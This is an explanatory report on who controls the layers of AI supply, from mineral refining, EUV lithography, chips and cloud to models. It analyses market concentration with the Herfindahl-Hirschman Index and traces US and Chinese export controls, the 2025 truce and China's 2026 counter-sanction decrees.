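# Fragmented control over AI chips, data centres and models: unilateral power and ways to coordinate it

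## The layers of AI supply and what makes one a point of control

The AI stack is the chain of inputs behind an AI service. It starts with refined minerals and the machines that make chips, followed by the chips, the data centres that house them, the models that developers train and run there, and the applications people use. Each step, or layer, has its own suppliers and rules. No country has all the layers within its borders, and at several layers one company or country supplies nearly everything the others need.

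This gives some companies and governments a control point, which is a place in the stack where one actor can refuse, limit or attach conditions to something that others need and cannot quickly replace. That company or government is the control point's holder. A unilateral cut-off occurs when a holder withdraws supply or access without the consent of those affected, or of other holders. The US government restricts which chips may go to China, the Chinese government restricts which minerals may go abroad, and a model developer can close a customer's account. No body decides when holders may use these powers or coordinates their decisions. People disagree about whether these powers should be combined or stay divided, and much of the answer depends on where the control points are and how strong each one is.

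### From refined minerals to models

Mineral supply is more concentrated in refining than in mining. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across the whole stack and put China's share at 99% of primary gallium, 93% of graphite processing, 90% of rare-earth processing and 79% of cobalt refining. Geology explains little of this. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the metal and Chinese plants refine most of it. Gallium, which some chips need in small amounts, has no ore of its own. Refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. The Chinese government therefore has the most control over this layer. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and for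 germanium, another minor metal used in electronics, and a year later it stopped all sales of both to American buyers.

Chipmaking machines come from a few firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Supply is most concentrated in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, among them the optics maker Zeiss. Because Zeiss is German, the German government also has authority over a part that ASML cannot do without.

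Several companies contribute to making an AI chip. Nvidia, in California, designs accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, and has more than 85% of the market, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of leading-edge AI chips. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor, which only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory. The governments of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have direct authority over these steps.

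Most developers rent their computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). All three are subject to US law wherever their data centres are, while the host country has authority over the building, its permits and its electricity supply. Access to electricity increasingly determines who can build. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a typical new generator now waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with less than two in 2008. Grid operators and permitting offices can hold up a project, and market shares do not reveal this because no dominant seller causes the delay.

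The best-known suppliers at the model layer are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. In the sample Akimitsu used, 79 of the 164 frontier models released in 2025 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and give customers access over a network. Others release open weights, which means they publish the model's parameters for download and cannot withdraw access afterwards.

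Most of the large companies work in more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out data centres and trains models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships from 36 model providers to about 9,700 organisations. The paper describes a network rather than a chain, because a firm can supply one partner while buying from another, and investment can run in a circle through three companies. Its map is densest around the large model providers. It lacks private deals that public documents omit, so an exclusive supply contract could create a point of control that outsiders can't see.

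### The legal instruments

A government with authority over a supplier still needs a legal tool to stop a sale. The most common is the export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item to a given country, company or person. The government publishes a list of controlled goods and technologies, and exporters apply for a licence to ship them. Officials consider the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, then approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, handles licensing in the United States, and the Ministry of Commerce handles it in China. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also run licensing systems. Because applicants have to name the buyer and the use, licensing also gives officials a record of who is buying what.

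The US Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for a particular product, destination or customer without issuing a public rule. It does this by sending the company a private notice called an is-informed letter. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one may still sell a similar product. Outsiders learn of the restriction only if the company or the department discloses it.

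The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships a chip directly to a customer in China. The seller still needs a US licence if the factory used American software or equipment of the kinds the rule names, and the chip or the customer falls within the rule's scope. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule gives Washington authority over companies that would not otherwise need its permission. The same shipment may also need a licence from Taiwan.

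Companies can also control access through their terms of service, the contract that a customer accepts before using a cloud or a model. The provider decides who may use the service, from which countries and for what purposes, and it can suspend an account when it concludes that a customer has broken the terms. Suspension works faster than an export control because it cuts off access to a hosted model immediately, while refusing an export licence blocks new shipments but leaves the customer with the chips it already owns.

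### Measuring concentration

Economists and antitrust agencies measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one supplier's share in per cent. A lone supplier gives 100², or 10,000, the maximum. A supplier with 90% contributes 8,100 by itself. If a single rival has the remaining 10%, the total is 8,200; if a hundred tiny rivals split it evenly, the total is 8,101. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, so 8,100 corresponds to about 1.2 suppliers and 1,410 to about seven. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

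Akimitsu applied the index to the layers of the stack, with figures as they stood in July 2026.

| Layer or step | What the share measures | Shares of | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Usage through the OpenRouter platform | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | Business spending on cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Supply of HBM | Firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
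| Advanced packaging | CoWoS packaging | Firms | 90% | 8,100 |
| Lithography | EUV scanners | Firms | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt | Refining | Countries | 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | Processing | Countries | 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite | Processing | Countries | 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium | Primary production | Countries | 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about a few dominant model developers concerns the least concentrated layer of AI supply, and that competition law can do little about the most concentrated layers. An antitrust agency can block a merger between cloud companies, but it cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or overrule a foreign state's policy on refining.

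The shares measure different things. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many competing models, and its figures leave out everyone who goes straight to a model developer's own app or interface. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity and omits the chips that a company keeps for its own use. It also adds up the squares of only three companies' shares. Synergy Research Group gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google 29%, 20% and 13%, which gives 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410. Its *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put their shares for the following quarter at 28%, 21% and 14%, which gives 1,421. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports a combined 67% for the second quarter of 2026, with Amazon down two points over the year and Google up two. The 63% and 67% totals may not rest on the same count, so they are weak evidence that the three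 companies' combined share is growing.

CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its packaging method, and a broader definition of the packaging market would probably lower TSMC's share. Akimitsu also omits the squared market shares of small, unlisted suppliers from the sums, so each figure is a minimum for the market as defined. The omission makes little difference where one supplier has nearly the whole market.

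A larger difficulty is that the table mixes firms and countries in one column. In the mineral rows, all Chinese refiners count as a single supplier, while in the cloud row, three American companies count as rivals. Counting by firm suits questions about price competition, and counting by country suits questions about government control, because a government can stop all the companies under its authority at once. Recounting the upper layers by country makes them look much more concentrated. The three American cloud companies become one supplier with 63%, which alone adds 3,969 to the index. The memory index is consistent with shares of roughly 57%, 22% and 21%, and combining the two South Korean firms raises it to about 6,600. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July 2026 and American developers 33%, which gives about 5,400 for models instead of 1,150. Akimitsu reports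 a similar 5,539 for models when counting releases by the developer's nationality, though from a partial year with only 23 models. Gallium and lithography stay at the top on either basis, but concentration rises much less from models to minerals than the table suggests.

A low index therefore does not protect users from a government order. An index of 1,150 is equivalent to about nine equal suppliers, so a customer whose developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt has alternatives. The index does not measure how many of those suppliers are under the same government's authority. One order can bind every developer in a country. An order can also single out one developer whose model a customer has built into its products and cannot replace within a week. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to this dispersed layer.

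### From trade dependence to network hubs

Albert Hirschman, the economist whose name the index carries, also gave the first full account of how trade turns into political power. In a 1945 book, he used Nazi Germany's trade with Central and Eastern Europe as his example. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* summarises the two mechanisms he described. In the influence effect, a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself, then threatens to interrupt it to extract concessions. In the supply effect, a state uses trade to build stockpiles and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners, which leaves other states with less leverage over it.

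Hirschman was concerned mainly with a strong state and its weaker partners. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument to networks, in which many parties depend on a few central intermediaries, or hubs. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, some services become more valuable with every additional user, and central firms learn faster because they handle more business. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, grew this way. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and a bank that wanted to leave had almost no alternative.

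A state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. For either, the state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator comply, even if the hub is on its territory. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, acting together, could both monitor financial messaging and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies cut other states off.

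Both effects have counterparts in the AI stack. Export licensing lets a government block a sale and see who wanted to buy. A cloud provider can close an account and see how much computing each customer uses. The fit is imperfect because ASML's position owes more to accumulated know-how than to network effects. A rival with an equally good scanner could sell it to one chipmaker without first persuading all the others. Farrell and Newman exclude from their account commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure.

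Farrell and Newman argue that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. They were replying to the older, more hopeful view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that interdependence usually runs in both directions, that networks have several competing hubs, and that lopsided positions tend to even out as others fill the gaps. The AI stack partly supports both views. Individual layers have stayed lopsided for years, but across layers the United States and China each hold something the other needs.

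### The conditions for leverage

The holder of an AI input has leverage when buyers have no quick substitute and when the holder has legal authority over the supplier, can exclude specific users while still serving the rest, can see who is using the input, and would be harmed less by a cut-off than the target would. A large market share does not by itself establish any of these conditions.

Whether buyers can replace a supplier is mostly a question of time. Fishman, who says a true chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, compares medical masks with rare earths. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, American shops ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, and the country no longer depended on China for masks. A typical rare-earth mining project, by contrast, takes nine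 years to reach production. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, hopes to break China's hold on rare earths in two years, but even that would leave the United States exposed for a long time.

Several governments may have legal authority at once. Where the hubs lie in more than one jurisdiction, Farrell and Newman expect states to need each other's cooperation to use them. In EUV lithography, for example, a Dutch company assembles the scanner, a German company supplies the optics, and the United States can claim authority because the product contains American technology. Any of the three governments may be able to stop a sale.

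A supplier's ability to exclude users and see who they are varies widely by layer. ASML sells EUV scanners to a few chipmakers and knows each of them well. A chip is small enough to resell, so its designer may not know where it ends up. Refined gallium is even harder to trace once a trader has mixed it with metal from elsewhere. The developer of a hosted model can see and close each account, although the person using it may not be the one named on it. A developer loses both powers once it publishes a model's weights.

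Whether a threat is believable depends on how much carrying it out would cost each side. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. That estimate comes from a model and should be treated with caution, and the comparison leaves out any US retaliation. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would remain large if the estimate were far off. US tariffs on Canada show the opposite case. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere, but a 25% tariff would have cost American households about $700 each, and Washington exempted most Canadian goods.

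Retaliation restores some of the mutual dependence that Keohane and Nye described. China answered US tariffs and export controls with tariffs, controls on critical minerals and restrictions on investment, and the two governments then retreated to what Eichengreen calls a "tactical truce". An actor that looks safe at the layer it controls may be exposed at another.

### Price and the loss of supply

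Monopolists usually profit by raising prices. With the minerals at the base of the AI stack, a higher price does little harm to the buyer, and Akimitsu shows why with a short piece of algebra. Let an input's price be p, the quantity that goes into one unit of the product x, and the total cost of that unit C. The input's share of cost is then

θ = px / C

and a small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. Take a device that costs $1,000 to make and contains $10 of some metal, so that θ is 1%. If the metal doubles in price, the device costs $1,010, an increase of 1%. If the price rises tenfold, the device costs $1,090. But if the metal becomes unobtainable and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer makes no devices at all, and $1,000 of production stops for want of $10 of material.

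Gallium makes up a smaller share of the cost of a finished chip than in this example. Electricity, by contrast, is the largest operating cost of running a model, so a rise in its price does reach the user. But it is also a small share of the full cost of a data centre, including the servers.

When an input is a small share of a buyer's costs, the buyer can more easily protect itself against losing its supply. The manufacturer in the example could store a year's supply of the metal for about 1% of a year's production costs, plus warehousing, and could pay a new supplier several times the going rate without much harm to its business. A stockpile delays the effects of a sudden cutoff. Buyers can stockpile metals and, up to a point, chips, but not access to a hosted model.

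According to Akimitsu, buyers have not already paid for alternatives because a new refinery needs assured raw material and customers, while the incumbent can cut its price below cost until the newcomer fails. Individual buyers have little reason to pay the higher price when their competitors do not. A government can change this by guaranteeing purchases or setting a minimum price, but governments tend to do so only after a scare.

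### How use wears a control point down

A cut-off raises prices outside the holder's territory, persuades buyers that it could happen again, and gives governments a reason to subsidise a replacement. This causes displacement, the shift of activity to another supplier, country or layer after one route closes. Eichengreen points out that, in Hirschman's terms, one state's influence effect provokes the other's supply effect. Since China's 2023 controls, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, none of which needs a new mine. According to a study that Akimitsu cites, producers could recover about five times current world output from existing bauxite and zinc processing.

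Countries that are not the target of a restriction also react to it. When the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, China concluded that it could be next. In 2015 it launched its own system for clearing payments in renminbi, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond American reach, although Fishman notes that the United States has not yet exploited its position in cloud services.

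But the erosion can be very slow. China still produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, two years after the controls began, and the concentration index for gallium was higher than in 2020. Announced projects are far from being working plants, and the dominant producer can still undercut them. The dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Fishman attributes this to the allies acting together, which made the euro, the pound and the yen look no safer than the dollar. A holder that acts alone gives customers a reason to switch to its allies' alternatives.

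A holder that tightens restrictions step by step, as American governments have tended to do, gives the target time to adapt. Fishman concludes that a government has to choose between two aims. To deter a future act, such as an invasion of Taiwan, it should let the other side grow dependent and keep the cut-off in reserve. To weaken a rival, it should cut supply now and accept that the rival will start building its own. Both policies have had supporters inside the Trump administration. Officials such as Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, pressed for tighter controls on chips for China, while Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wanted to sell enough of them to get the country "addicted". The policies conflict because selling chips to China eases its shortage, while withholding them strengthens the case for a Chinese replacement.

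## Licences on chipmaking machines, chips and minerals

The United States, the Netherlands and China all use export licensing to block physical inputs to AI, and the United States and China also apply their rules to goods made abroad. Since late 2024, these two countries have often used these powers in response to each other. A truce has suspended some of them since November 2025 and expires in January 2027.

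### From a listed item to a refusal

A control list usually defines an item by technical limits. For AI chips, the main US measure is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Such a limit covers chips that nobody has designed yet, but it also lets manufacturers design chips that stay below it. For example, Nvidia made the H20, a downgraded AI chip, to keep selling to China.

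When an item needs a licence, whether the exporter gets one depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to approve it. Officials doing case-by-case review don't start from that presumption. A government can therefore reopen a market by changing the review policy, without removing any item from its control list.

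The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of companies it considers security risks. American firms need a licence to supply them, which the department will probably refuse. A listed company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 the department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. Officials add the listed owners' stakes together, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If one listed company holds 30% of a business and another holds 25%, the business comes under the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. An exporter that knows a business has a listed owner but not the size of the stake has to find out or apply for a licence.

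The last step is to reach goods made abroad, and the details can determine whether a listing has any effect. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian cloud company, without Footnote 4, a marker that extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed buying Nvidia's processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, arguing that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, leaving out Footnote 4 matters mainly for weaker chips.

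### The H20 and the H200

On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to ship the H20 to China "for the indefinite future". The H20 exchanges data quickly with other chips, which raised concern that Chinese buyers could build supercomputers from it. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia disclosed the restriction six days later. The department then confirmed that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, they reported. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge shows how much one private letter can cost a company that has already built its product for one market. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia's filing to investors is the only public record of the letter. In July the department reversed its position, again without publishing a document, and sales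 resumed.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee. The A100 and H100 were in theory still under the export controls, even though they are older and weaker than the H200, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

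The formal rule followed in January 2026 and closed that gap by covering weaker chips too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule applies to users in China and Macau. Exporters must make nine certifications, including one that caps sales of a chip to China at half of its US sales, measured in processing performance. The bureau put the rule into effect on the day of publication, without asking for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

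The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. A chip shipped to China straight from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to import its TSMC-made chips into the United States, have an independent laboratory test them, and export them again. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation, issued the day after the bureau released the rule, that put a 25% tariff on advanced chips entering the country for customers elsewhere. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* instead puts the government's share at 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, which appears to refer to an earlier arrangement. Under either arrangement, the government earns money from the sales it approves as safe.

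The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Alibaba could therefore get a more favourable review for H200s going to a data centre in Hangzhou than for the same chips going to one in Singapore.

Sales to China needed Chinese as well as American approval. During 2025 the Chinese government had barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), one proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. By July 2026 officials were reportedly prepared to allow in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models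 on Chinese processors.

In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The shortage raised prices on the unofficial market, where a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Howard Lutnick had hoped to get China "addicted" to American chips, and Chinese officials limited purchases because they agreed that buying the chips could make China dependent on them.

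In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company did not say whether the halt was permanent. By then the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers. Within twenty months, US officials, Chinese officials and Nvidia had each stopped or restricted sales of Nvidia chips to China.

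### Dutch licences for ASML

In 2019 ASML was about to sell an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer for the first time when the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, stopped the deal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers then turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light and prints coarser patterns. They can still make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more and yields fewer working chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI processors are made this way.

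The Dutch government began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV machines in September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, for which ASML had until then needed a US licence. ASML could still sell to Chinese customers, who bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

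A licence on a machine gives a government control for longer than a licence on a chip, because the machine's owner needs spare parts, software updates and maintenance for years. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end servicing as well as sales. Critics reply that Chinese companies could take apart and copy the scanners they already have. ASML would lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue by the usual estimate, and up to $9 billion if it lost all its Chinese sales.

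The Dutch case also shows that one government can want a control while another country's industry loses money from it. Dutch critics complain that Washington has pushed their government around for years while American companies get exemptions, and they cite Nvidia's licensed sales to China. The complaint has some force, because US officials chose to allow H200 sales to China again and could collect a tariff on them, while the Dutch government gave up sales at American urging.

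### China's controls on minerals

On 3 December 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issued a notice, translated by CSET (2024), that barred exports of all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users or for military purposes. It also barred, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Thomson Reuters notes that, unlike earlier Chinese export rules, the ban covered re-exports through third countries. For example, a trader in another country could not lawfully buy Chinese gallium and resell it to an American factory.

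The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening restrictions on chips. The Chinese government had no comparable control over chips, so it restricted minerals instead. But China mines only 36% of the world's antimony, so American buyers had far more alternatives for antimony than for gallium.

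The rare-earth controls followed a similar course. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the Chinese government required export licences for seven rare-earth elements. In October it extended the controls to more elements and to related technology and services, and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Mondaq's *2025*, a review of that year's sanctions and export controls, reports that one of the October notices contained a Chinese version of the American ownership test. Officials would in principle refuse a licence if the buyer was on a Chinese control list or was at least half owned by a company on one.

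The October package also covered any foreign technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $1 million machine would meet that threshold with $1,000 of Chinese rare earths. A higher threshold would have exempted many products that contain rare earths, because these materials are cheap compared with the products.

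This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the foreign direct product rule, but it would probably be harder to enforce. The American rule applies to factories that use certain tools and software, which come from a few suppliers who can keep track of them. The Chinese rule depends on traces of material that may have passed through several traders and component makers. China suspended the October package within weeks, so we don't know whether its officials could enforce the 0.1% test on foreign manufacturers.

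### The truce and what each side gave up

In autumn 2025 the dispute spread quickly from one layer to another. The United States issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, and the Chinese government announced the wider rare-earth controls in early October. Trump then threatened a 100% duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea.

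According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, along with its measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries. In return, Fortune (2025) reported, China would suspend its additional rare-earth controls and end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. It would also issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to US users and their suppliers.

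In effect, the United States eased its restrictions on who could buy chips and other controlled technology, and China eased its restrictions on what Americans could buy from its refineries. But the United States kept its technical limits on chips and still refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell line to China. China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on supplying the US military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VOA (2026).

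Both governments later extended the arrangement, but only by two months. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the extension in September 2026, and each government issued its own notice in November. China's pause on the 2024 minerals ban had a separate expiry date, and the Ministry of Commerce extended the pause on 24 November.

| Control | Government | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
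|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for US buyers | China | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users | China | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | In force, eased by general licences |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
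| Wider rare-earth controls, including the 0.1% test | China | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Companies cannot safely rely on such a pause. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that the Commerce Department can bring the rule back without further notice and advises exporters to check their customers' ownership now. The pause on minerals gives American buyers time to build up stocks.

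### Obeying one state and breaching another's law

In April 2026 the Chinese government issued two decrees that put foreign companies at risk when they follow other countries' restrictions. Decree 834 covers supply-chain security. According to the English text in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), Article 15 allows officials to investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions with Chinese partners and causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. The government can then bar the company from trading with China or investing there, and can forbid Chinese businesses from dealing with it. Organisations inside China, including the company's own subsidiaries, must carry out these measures.

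Decree 835 concerns foreign laws that China considers to improperly extend a state's jurisdiction beyond its borders. According to Reed Smith (2026), once the Ministry of Justice and other agencies identify a foreign measure as improper, nobody may implement it or help to do so. The government may put a foreign company that does so on a Malicious Entity List, and may freeze its assets in China or fine it. A Chinese business that suffers losses can also sue for compensation.

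If a European toolmaker's home government withdraws its licence to service a Chinese chip factory, the toolmaker would break the law at home by continuing to send engineers and parts. But if it stops, it may face an investigation in China for interrupting normal business. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) describes this risk of investigation for any company that ends a contract to comply with foreign sanctions.

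Gathering information could create a second conflict, because US export rules require sellers to find out who owns a customer and who will use the chips. Article 13 of Decree 834 allows officials to act against supply-chain investigations inside China, but only if the investigations break some other Chinese rule. The article therefore does not outlaw ordinary checks on customers, though it gives Chinese companies another reason to refuse to answer an American supplier's questions.

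It is uncertain how often companies will face this choice. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) says the decrees leave key terms undefined and lack detailed guidelines, which gives officials wide discretion. Officials have used similar powers cautiously. China listed 113 parties under an older sanctions law in 2024 but only 39 in 2025, and Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* says most of the law's targets have been defence companies with little business in China. In May 2026 the Ministry of Commerce did issue an order forbidding compliance with US sanctions, but it protected five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. A similar order covering chips or chipmaking machines would be a much larger step, because it would punish companies that China still needs.

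### Whether mutual dependence deters cut-offs

If each government can hurt the other at a different layer, both have a reason to hold back. The best evidence that this happens is a set of restrictions the United States prepared but did not impose. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the additions. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Kessler wanted to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. The department had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials had already judged these companies to be security risks, so the delay was not due to a lack of grounds.

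The United States showed restraint only after China had shown that it could disrupt foreign manufacturing. China's dominance in gallium was just as great in 2024, yet the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions. The Trump administration sent the H20 letter in the same month that China imposed its first rare-earth licences, and issued the Affiliates Rule five months later. American policy changed after China's October controls threatened a much larger share of foreign manufacturing. Dependence on a supplier seems to deter a government much more when the supplier has recently exploited it than when it never has.

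The events of November 2026 also show how narrow the truce is. On 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips for data centres outside China that Chinese companies could use. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later the United States added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and six other Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, to the Entity List. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). The next day China extended its pause on the minerals ban.

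Both governments were still avoiding the measures they had agreed to suspend, and the United States was restricting China's access to chips by other means. Mutual dependence may explain why China extended the pause rather than retaliating, but the tariff negotiations under way at the time may too, and they mattered to far more of its economy. The two-month extension is also a small commitment, because China can let the ban return in January.

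Each government is meanwhile trying to depend less on the other. Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia hardware for their leading models, and Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's processors. If that succeeds, an American cut-off will hurt Chinese developers less, and the Chinese government will have less reason to keep exporting minerals in return for chips.

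## Control over data centres and rented computing

An export licence applies to a shipment, and a customer who rents computing receives none. A developer in Beijing can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data there over a network and download the finished model, while the chips stay in Malaysia. This remote access gave Chinese companies a legal way to use Nvidia processors that they could not import.

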